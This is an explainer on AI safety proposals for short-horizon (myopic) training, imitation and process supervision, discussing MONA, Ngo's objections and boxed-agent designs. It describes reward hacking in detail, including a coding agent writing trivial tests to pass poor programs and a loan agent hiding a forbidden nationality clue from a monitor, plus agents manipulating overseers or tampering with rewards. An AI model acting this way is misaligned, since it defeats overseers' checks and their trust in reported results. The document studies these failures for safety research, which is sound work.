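# Proposals to keep short horizons, imitation and process supervision in frontier AI training

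## Which features of chat assistants do these proposals want to keep, and why?

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, are mostly large language models, which produce text or computer commands one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers made the chat assistants of 2022 by training a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, then tuning it lightly on people's ratings of single replies. Since late 2024 they have added long runs of trial and error that reward the model for results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

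Some AI safety researchers think the older way of training chat assistants had safety advantages that developers are now giving up, and they propose keeping parts of it. One proposal is to keep training horizons short, so that training reinforces an action based only on what happens soon after it. Another is to spend most of the computing power on imitation. A third is to reward sound steps instead of good results. These ideas come from different people, and one could be wrong without undermining the others.

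### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers take a very large body of mostly human text and repeatedly adjust the model to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. They picked the question to expose mistakes, and GPT-3 can do better when the prompt sets up a question-and-answer format. Still, pretraining had taught it to write likely continuations, which are not always true.

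The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. About 40 OpenAI contractors wrote good replies to a range of requests, and the model learned to predict those replies just as it had learned to predict web pages. For the cannonball question, a contractor might have written that the pumpkin will burst. Both stages are forms of imitation learning, since the model reproduces behaviour that someone has demonstrated.

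The next stage works differently. In reinforcement learning (RL) a model acts, receives a score called a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its rewards from people's judgements, in three steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same request, and contractors rank them. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine at a time.
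2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a number that predicts the ranking. The larger the gap between two replies, the surer the prediction: a lead of one point stands for a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty holds it close to the fine-tuned version.

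After this training, the model, now named InstructGPT, answered the cannonball question by first explaining that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listing some likely outcomes, including the destruction of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected this was partly why the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

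All this tuning took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), while fine-tuning took 4.9 and RLHF 60. Yet contractors preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Outcome-based RL checks the result with a program instead of a human judge. The cannonball question would have to change, because no simple program can mark the answer. A program could mark the answer to "If the pumpkin is 50 metres away and the ball travels at 100 metres per second, how many seconds pass before it hits?" Ignoring air resistance, the answer is 0.5, and the program can compare that with the model's answer. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language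 Models* (2026) defines it by its use of a fixed, deterministic check in place of human feedback.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model makes 16 attempts. In each it first writes out its reasoning, the chain of thought, and then puts a final answer in a set format. The reward depends on the answer and the format, and nothing constrains the reasoning. Training then compares each attempt with its siblings:

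advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts arrive at 0.5 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the correct attempts more likely, including any muddled reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek deliberately skipped fine-tuning this model on human examples, on the theory that they cap performance and keep a model from finding better, non-human ways of reasoning.

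### Episodes, horizons and reward hacking

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last reward. In InstructGPT's training, episodes were very short, with one request, one reply and one score. An episode of RL on mathematics is also a single reply, but it can contain long reasoning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that episodes were more than 10,000 tokens long for the first generation of reasoning models. Episodes are longer still for software agents, which open files, edit them and run commands. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training episodes of tens or hundreds of actions in which the agent is typically judged only once, by tests at the end.

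The horizon is how far after an action a reward can come and still affect how training reinforces that action. Designers often set it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the training myopic. An episode can therefore be long while the horizon is short, as in Google DeepMind's MONA method.

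Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers did not want. Flattery is an everyday example. People tend to rate praise above criticism, so an assistant learns to praise weak business plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this a single-step hack, because one bad reply is enough to collect the reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that work together. In their example, a coding agent writes its own tests, which are correct but very easy, and then writes a poor program that passes them.

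Hacks are common on long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long technical tasks, found agents trying to exploit the test or its environment in 13.8% of attempts. The benchmark tested finished models, so this result does not show which part of their training led to the behavior.

### The danger behind each feature

The proposals keep horizons short to prevent multi-step hacks. Over a long episode, an agent can tamper with the tools people use to check it, or reach situations no overseer understands, and training will reinforce the whole plan if the final score is high. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, raises the broader worry that a task such as running a business for profit rewards gathering resources and influence, and that enough training on such tasks could produce a system that seeks power in general.

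Supporters of imitation argue that a model trained to copy people has little pressure to become more capable than they are. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, argues that pure language modelling never teaches a model to plan ahead, and so gives it no reason to deceive strategically. RL on hard problems, it argues, rewards planning and can keep improving a model beyond human level. The essay accepts RLHF on the grounds that it makes a model more helpful without making it much more capable.

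Process supervision rewards a system for each step that people can see is sensible, rather than for its results. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research organisation Ought argued that a sufficiently able system will find it easier to corrupt any measure of results than to do the work, for instance by compromising sensors or institutions. If people reward the steps instead, the system has no outcome measure to game.

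### The features come apart

The four kinds of training combine the features in different ways.

| Training method | Short horizon? | Compute mainly on imitation? | Rewards for steps instead of results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, one token | Yes, it is imitation | No rewards, but every token gets its own correction |
| RLHF on single replies | Yes, one reply | Yes, at the scale of 2022 | Neither: the score reflects how the whole reply reads |
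| RL on maths answers | Partly: one reply, but long reasoning before the reward | Only while the RL run stays small | No, the final answer decides |
| RL on day-long software tasks | No, up to hundreds of actions before the reward | Only while the RL run stays small | Usually not, the final tests decide |

The entries in the imitation column depend on how much RL a model gets. A little RL on maths answers leaves a model that is still mostly a product of human text, but a great deal of it may change that. The "partly" in the maths row depends on how one counts steps. Farquhar and colleagues treat everything a model writes before the environment responds as one step, however long, so by their definition a maths answer has the shortest possible horizon. That definition does little to address the worry that a model could scheme inside its chain of thought.

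A developer can also adopt one feature and lose another. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded an ordinary RL agent at each step, but in all three of their test settings it still learned multi-step hacks, because later rewards reinforced earlier actions. Cui and colleagues give software agents credit for individual actions, but they also pass some credit back to earlier actions and keep the final test result in the score. DeepSeek used imitation to train smaller models on the outputs of its RL-trained one, a technique called distillation, so much of what the smaller models imitate came from outcome-based training.

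### What reasoning models changed

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale RL with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. DeepSeek published its own recipe four months later, and other developers took a similar approach. This weakened all three features. Developers shifted to rewarding results, and RL took a growing share of compute. In a review of 2025 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that RL "gobbled up the compute" that developers had intended for pretraining.

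Episodes also grew longer, though developers rarely publish their length. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, training at the edge of what agents could do in 2025 would take more than a million tokens per episode, with a single pass or fail at the end. In November 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* a coding model it had trained to carry one task across several context windows (the text a model can take in at once), and reported that the model had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

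Pretraining still comes first, and DeepSeek's finished model still had a round of training on human-style preferences for general questions. Under these proposals, developers would therefore keep imitation as the base of the model and restore the short episodes and small RL runs they have already stopped using.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who favour these features often treat two separate claims as one. The first is that short horizons, imitation and light tuning are the reason chat assistants turned out fairly safe. The second is that much stronger systems will also be safe if developers keep these features. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, the features might have kept assistants safe mainly by keeping them weak, in which case they offer little to a developer who wants a strong system.

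The claim about the past has some support. In late 2025, Hubinger judged that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and thought it increasingly unlikely that pretraining alone produces a system with dangerous aims. He also noted that developers had so far done little training on long-term goals in the real world. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. If people can still read what a model did and spot the problem, ordinary correction might explain most of the good record, whatever the training method. It is hard to tell whether the training method or ordinary correction explains the record, because the assistants with the simplest training were also the least capable.

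Not everyone accepts that chat assistants have a good safety record. InstructGPT made up facts and usually followed harmful instructions, so the early assistants were "safe" only in the sense that they showed no sign of pursuing long-term goals of their own. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds serious misalignment in recent models and attributes it mostly to the way RL grades tasks that are hard to check. If that diagnosis is right, it somewhat supports the claim that early assistants were safe in this sense, because the problems appeared where developers had moved away from the earlier training methods.

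Cohen and Hutter make the strongest version of the claim about future systems in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. An opposing argument appears in the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It holds that a system that goes on to invent whole new fields needs some objective to test its new ideas against, so that it can decide which to keep. On this view, the more the system learns from that objective, the less of its behaviour comes from human text, and the decency it picked up in pretraining is diluted. One participant disagreed and thought it more likely than not that sustained character training would preserve a model's decency through long-horizon RL, but was less sure that this would hold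 for superintelligence.

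## How does training with a short horizon work?

Researchers use "myopic" to describe an episode that ends early, training that ignores later rewards within an episode, or a model whose goals don't extend to the future. A developer can directly set the episode length and the horizon, which is how far ahead training counts rewards. The model's goals are a by-product of training, and neither setting determines them.

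### Why short-horizon training can produce a far-sighted model

Training on short episodes penalises a model that gives up score now for the sake of something later, but not one that pursues a later goal by scoring well. For example, two chat models might be trained on single replies. The first model's only goal is a high score on the current reply. The second model's goal is to have influence next year, and it predicts that developers will release it if it scores well now. Both write the best-scoring reply they can and earn the same score, so training doesn't favour either.

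In a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode. He includes training on short episodes meant to teach long-term planning. His point is relevant to most short-horizon proposals, because an agent with no foresight is useless for most work, so the designers have to restore some.

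Models can also acquire foresight without being rewarded for it. Next-token prediction has the shortest possible horizon, yet language models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to imitation, since the people who wrote the training text were planning ahead and the model reproduces the patterns their planning left.

### The objectives

An RL agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state it reaches. Write r(i) for the reward that the policy's action earns at step i, and T for the last step of the episode. At each step, ordinary RL looks for the policy that maximises

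r(i) + E[ γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) ]

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor and E[…] is an expected value, the average over the ways the rest of the episode might go. Because of the terms inside the brackets, an action that earns no reward now still becomes more likely if it tends to lead to reward later, which lets RL find plans that nobody taught it.

Myopic optimisation drops those terms and maximises only

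r(i)

which is the same as setting γ to 0. The agent now has no reason to open a file that it will need three steps later, unless someone rewards the opening itself.

MONA has someone do that. It maximises

rᴵ(i) + rᴬ(i)

where rᴵ(i) is the immediate reward, meaning whatever the environment pays for this step alone, and rᴬ(i) is the approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model or a written rule, and in practice one rating can cover both parts.

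Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as replacing one source of foresight with another. In ordinary RL, foresight comes from optimisation, as the agent learns by trial which actions lead to reward. MONA instead supplies foresight through the reward, which already includes the overseer's forecast. The agent may still take actions that only help much later, but training reinforces them because the overseer expected them to help.

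A developer can also settle for something in between. With M-step myopia, training counts the rewards of the next M steps and leaves the overseer to judge what lies beyond:

E[ rᴵ(i) + γ·rᴵ(i+1) + … + γᴹ·rᴵ(i+M) + rᴬ(i+M+1) ]

M-step myopia counts rewards in full, or nearly so, up to M steps ahead and gives no weight to later ones, whereas a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. When M is at its smallest, the method is essentially MONA, and when M covers the whole episode, it is ordinary RL.

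The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because rewards from outside the window still have some indirect effect on the agent's choices. Suppose training judges each action by that day's reward and the next day's. Tomorrow's reward depends on what the agent does tomorrow, and training shapes that action partly by the reward of the day after, which therefore influences today's choice too. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than the effect of optimising for the distant reward directly.

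A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In one three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and collects 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead pursues a medium-term gain and ends with −91. As a rule of thumb, a longer horizon makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, but nobody has proved this as a theorem.

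### A worked example

For example, a coding agent might write tests and then a program to pass them. An overseer rates the tests, and the program later earns a reward for passing.

| The agent's first action | Approval for the tests | Later reward for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Write easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary RL without discounting reinforces the easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward, 1.8 against 1.4. Myopic training counts only the reward for the test-writing step, so it reinforces the thorough tests, which earn 0.9 there against 0.8 for the easy ones. It still trains the programming step, but on that step's own reward, so the agent learns to score as well as it can on whatever tests it has written.

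The overseer only had to consider thorough tests somewhat more useful than easy ones. It did not have to catch the agent cheating, or even know that the cheat existed, which is the method's main attraction. But the method can fail if the overseer's judgment is wrong. If the overseer had rated the easy tests 0.95, myopic training would have reinforced them too.

If the overseer waits for the program's score before rating the tests and adds that score to its own opinion, the approvals become 1.4 and 1.8, and myopic training picks the easy tests, as ordinary RL did. If the overseer gives the score a weight of w instead, the comparison is 0.9 + 0.5w against 0.8 + 1.0w, and the easy tests win when w is above 0.2. Ordinary RL with a discount factor of w would make the same comparison. An overseer who looks at results therefore lengthens the horizon again, even though the training code still ignores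 every later reward.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if it could raise its score by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects within an episode, the incentive exists exactly when a path leads from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that the agent is maximising when it acts.

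Write a(i) for the action at step i and s(i) for the state that follows it. In ordinary RL, a path runs

a(i) → s(i) → s(i+1) → … → s(j) → r(j)

for every later step j. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and every reward from step i to the end of the episode. In MONA, the only rewards that count for a(i) are rᴵ(i) and rᴬ(i), and both hang directly on s(i). So the theorem gives the agent a control incentive over s(i), rᴵ(i) and rᴬ(i), and over no later state or reward.

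In the example, the agent has no incentive to write tests that make the programming step easier, because the program's reward does not count when it writes the tests. But it can still gain by making the overseer think well of the tests. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under MONA can benefit from persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well.

The theorem applies to the training objective, and a trained model does not necessarily pursue what its objective rewards. The two models at the start of this section would have identical diagrams.

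### Six ways to construct the approval

Since everything now rests on the approval reward, the overseer's method matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally, and approves of an action if it would help. The agent gains nothing from a plan that only it could carry out.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be given that the agent will carry on, without watching what the agent then does. This allows more, because people can judge many plans that they could not devise or execute. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
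3. The overseer asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a hired research team. Traders might foresee that easy tests will lead to a high score and bid accordingly, without mentioning that the score would be undeserved.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or in the world, and bases approval on the reward that results. A hack now pays if the agent can nudge the overseer into completing it unawares.
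5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer bases approval on the outcome. With a perfect simulator the incentives are much like those of ordinary RL. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reward for exploiting features of the world that the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer lets the real episode play out, looks at the final reward and repeats the calculation that ordinary RL would have made. This is ordinary RL under another name.

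Near the top of the list, training rewards a strategy only if a person can imagine where it leads and likes what they imagine, while near the bottom it rewards any strategy that works. Making approval depend more on outcomes lets training discover strategies, both good and bad, that the overseer would never have thought of.

It is hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable sources of approval, as prediction markets show. Farquhar and colleagues' blog post on MONA lists them as acceptable, but a reader objected that traders might bet correctly on a plan that no single person understands. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, agreed that if a market gave the approval, one could no longer claim that individual humans understood the strategy.

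Shah was also willing to relax the rule against looking at results. In the same discussion, he considered an agent that books a restaurant table through a website, whose inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu" when the agent needed "Book". He recommended letting the overseer see the page that each click brings up, since this seemed safe and would prevent a lot of silly errors. The rule is therefore strictest where an outcome could mislead the overseer, which one page of a booking site is unlikely to do.

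The ranking rests mostly on argument. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) made a first small attempt to test part of it, using a grid game where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Heath replaced exact approval with two learned models, one predicting whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned enough to hack or to do much else. Heath's reward also needs examples of the hack to learn from, so it loses MONA's advantage of working against hacks that nobody has noticed.

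### Why RLHF on single replies is already nearly myopic

RLHF on single replies fits the MONA pattern closely. The episode ends with the rating, so nothing that happens afterwards, such as whether the user's business plan fails, can affect how the reply is reinforced. The rating is also a kind of forecast, because a rater who prefers one piece of advice usually expects it to serve the user better. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that human feedback often contains foresight and that agents can learn from it myopically.

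Training on human ratings of single replies is only nearly myopic, because one score reinforces every token of the reply. The opening sentence therefore gets credit for setting up the conclusion. The horizon is hundreds of steps long if each token counts as a step. A developer can also lengthen it while still using human ratings, by asking people to rate whole conversations or to rate advice after seeing how it worked out.

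Such a scheme does not reduce flattery, because the agent still has an incentive to please the rater, which the theorem does not rule out. MONA adds to RLHF mainly in tasks with many actions, where an overseer judges each action in turn and the environment can also provide rewards.

### Two forerunners: the approval-directed agent and the boxed agent

Farquhar and colleagues took the idea of approval from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In Christiano's example, an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

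Christiano's main argument for this kind of training was that mistakes do less damage. An agent with slightly wrong goals has reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if an overseer rates an agent's actions carelessly, the agent just works carelessly, and the overseer will probably notice. The drawback is that a decision has to look good to both the overseer and the agent, so the weaker judge limits its quality. Christiano hoped to raise that limit by improving overseers and agents together, in small steps.

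He also saw that Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate a detour 0.999 even when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, Arthur takes the detour.

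Christiano was describing how an agent makes decisions, which falls under the third meaning of myopia (what the model itself cares about). MONA, by contrast, is a training method. Training Arthur on Hugh's approval may produce an agent that cares about Hugh's approval, or one that cares about something else and has learned what Hugh likes.

Another forerunner limits the agent's horizon to a single episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent can plan as far ahead as the end of the episode, but it maximizes only that episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator,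 who can't leave without ending the episode. Gaining power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward it maximizes.

The agent also has to believe this, and Cohen and colleagues found that their own design does not guarantee that it will. The computer stores the reward in a memory cell. An agent might suspect that the stored number is what counts, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits that suspicion as well as it fits the truth. They concluded more generally that a causal diagram with good properties does not by itself ensure that the agent behaves well. The same caution applies to MONA's theorem.

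Their remedy biases the agent's beliefs towards models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. They assumed that modelling the room alone takes less memory than modelling both the room and the outside world. Under that assumption, and provided that nobody tampers with the computer, they proved that the probability of the agent eventually settling permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor.

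These results are about the long run. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before the agent has learned enough, and the agent can still give the operator a convincing but wrong answer. Nobody could build the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats the result and the admission that the design is impractical.

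### Ngo's case against myopic training

In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that an agent without long-term aims would be safer, but doubted that short-horizon training was a good way to get one. His first objection was that it makes supervision more difficult. Someone training an agent to send emails can normally wait for the reply before rewarding it, but a myopic overseer must judge each email when the agent sends it. To train a Go program like AlphaGo this way, people would have needed to know beforehand how good each move was, which Ngo thought would have delayed it by years or decades. Farquhar and colleagues concede this drawback and do not recommend MONA for current systems.

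The more theoretical objection is that the short horizon may do no work. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Ngo showed that for any such approval there is an ordinary reward R that makes the same behaviour optimal over a long horizon:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The formula takes the approval for an action and subtracts the best approval the agent can get next.

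The coding example shows this, with γ set to 1 and the program's reward treated as the approval for the second step. Subtracting that approval from the approval for the tests gives thorough tests a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and easy tests 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Nothing follows the program, so it keeps its reward of 0.5 or 1.0. The totals are 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for easy ones, so ordinary RL picks the thorough tests. Under both kinds of training, the agent does well by working out which actions the overseer thinks have good long-term effects, so Ngo saw no reason to expect the myopic version to think less about the future.

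Shah replied to Ngo in the discussion under the essay and agreed that myopic training need not produce a myopic thinker. But he asked why anyone would make the conversion, since the overseer has already worked out how much each action contributes and the converted reward makes the agent work it out again.

The equivalence also fails if the agent can interfere with its rewards, as Ngo noted. If it finds a way to make the program's score read 10 instead of 1.0, easy tests total 9.8 under the converted reward and ordinary RL reinforces them, while myopic training still compares 0.9 with 0.8. Ngo thought this mattered little, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way of altering its own training code. He may be right about that, but the agents in MONA's experiments that learned multi-step hacks under ordinary RL did so without breaking into anything.

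Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Ngo concluded that a forecast good enough to train a competitive agent is also good enough to mislead the supervisor who makes it. In one example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and spreads propaganda through the book. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest. A supervisor who predicts it in detail in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it and approves the paragraph. A vague prediction would avoid this, but a supervisor limited to vague predictions could not train an agent to build a rocket, because that requires knowing months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

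Shah argued in defence that errors in approval, unlike errors in reward, tend to be harmless. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that earned points by driving in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo replied that a person who watched that closely could also have fixed the reward. They agreed that they differed over whether people can judge an action without predicting its consequences. Shah thought they could if the overseer was more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He accepted that feedback for an agent more capable than its overseer would probably have to focus on consequences.

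That concession matters because Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for strongly superhuman systems. Part of their answer is the second method on their list, which relies on evaluation being easier than invention. They also prove that MONA can outdo a human expert. If the approval for each action equals the total reward the expert would go on to earn after it, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. If the approval is based on an optimal policy instead, MONA becomes optimal too, but optimal for the environment's reward. If that reward has a loophole, approval that predicts it perfectly will train the agent to exploit the loophole, which is Ngo's equivalence in another form. MONA's safety therefore depends on approval that reflects what the overseer understands and wants and does not perfectly predict the reward.

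Shah suggested in 2020 that an overseer could reduce the cost by watching the whole episode before rating each action separately. Ngo objected that if the agent's actions together fooled the overseer, every one of them would receive high approval. The MONA paper rules out this kind of approval for the same reason.

Evan Hubinger raised an exception for training that scores the agent only on how closely its output matches what the overseer would have produced. The overseer then never judges the consequences of the agent's actions, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating the overseer. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that such agents could compete. He ended up in favour of adding some myopic supervision to mostly non-myopic training.

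### Limits that MONA's designers acknowledge

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, an agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some runs, although their penalty for long programs meant that the hack was not worthwhile in the end. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to spot and do less harm. Letting the agent explain an action before the overseer rates it can help the overseer, but the agent can also use the explanation to make a bad action look good.

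The length of a step is therefore an important choice. A turn of dialogue or a single request to a website is a natural unit, but the right length depends on what the agent could do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which it could cause unacceptable harm by itself. This may allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but the researchers do not know how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman one. Shorter steps also require more judgements from the overseer.

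An agent can also find a multi-step hack by accident. The first step may look good in its own right, and once the agent has taken it, the rest of the hack may lie within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent deliberately searching for such hacks, because few long deceptions begin with a step that would have earned approval anyway.

Their last concern is about goals that come from something other than the short-horizon reward. Developers may give a model a lasting character, or training may leave it with aims that differ from its reward. Such a model could reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a plan, even though short-horizon RL gives it no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues do not think this is bound to happen, but they call it a reasonable worry and trace it largely to discussions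 like Ngo's.

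## Did short-horizon training prevent reward hacking when it was tested?

Short-horizon training prevented reward hacking in small experiments. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three artificial settings, two with a language model and one with a simple grid game. In all three, ordinary RL learned a multi-step hack and earned more of the reward that training measured, while MONA did not learn the hack and did better at what the designers wanted. A fourth setting showed no difference between the methods. Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on the long tasks that developers now use to train agents.

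In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same rewards. For MONA, the researchers split each episode into one-step episodes before training. Any difference in results should therefore come from the horizon.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first setting is a real version of the coding example in the previous section. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models from 2024. It received a simple Python problem, such as checking whether a triangle has two equal sides, then wrote ten tests and a program to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

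A second copy of the model, which did not learn during training, scored the agent's tests from 0 to 1. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well, so ten copies of one trivial test could earn full marks. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers checked whether the programs worked by running them on separate, better tests that the agent never saw.

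Both agents improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary RL agent was already writing narrower tests. One problem required a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences and single letters.

After about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was clearly hacking. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test, and because of the length penalty it earned slightly more reward than a program that sorts. Later in training, the agent settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

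Across ten runs of each method, MONA ended with a lower measured reward than ordinary RL but did much better on the held-out tests, where ordinary RL did badly. MONA's measured reward is lower almost by definition, because MONA is not designed to maximise the total, so the held-out tests are the real evidence. Agents under both methods tried the hack during training, so MONA's agents did not avoid learning it just because they never came across it.

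The overseer in the earlier worked example slightly preferred thorough tests, but nothing in this experiment's reward favoured them. The MONA agent probably wrote better tests because Gemini already tended to write them, and MONA, unlike ordinary RL, did not train that habit away. If Gemini had started out writing trivial but correct tests, MONA might well have left that habit in place too.

Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers also had to make it worse before training by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, the agent trained with ordinary RL still learned to hack, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. Farquhar and colleagues think the prompt subtly affected what the agent tried during training. The results also depended on how often the starting model tried to hack. In early versions of the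 task it rarely did, and both methods produced well-behaved agents.

### A loan decision with a forbidden clue

In the second setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It wrote a summary of the relevant facts, which was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. The model gained 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't. A monitor, which was another copy of the model, deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

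The researchers rigged the data so that cheating would pay. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" if not. Then they reversed 30% of the labels at random, and made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most

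0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

points per decision, while one that uses it can reach 1.

In five runs of each method, MONA's decisions scored about 0.4 and ordinary RL's scored higher. The monitor rarely penalized either agent, with average penalties below 0.002. The ordinary RL agent had learned to convey nationality through the summary's wording without mentioning it.

A high score alone does not prove that an agent relies on nationality, so the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English, or the reverse, and kept everything else the same, including the label. This swap should not affect the score of an agent that ignores nationality, but an agent that relies on it will reject applicants it should accept, and its score will fall sharply. The swap greatly reduced the ordinary RL agent's score, which shows that nationality was causing its decisions, and left the MONA agent's score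 almost unchanged.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general account of this kind of behaviour, using agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. The loan task fits this account because using nationality could earn up to 0.6 extra points per decision and the monitor deducted almost nothing.

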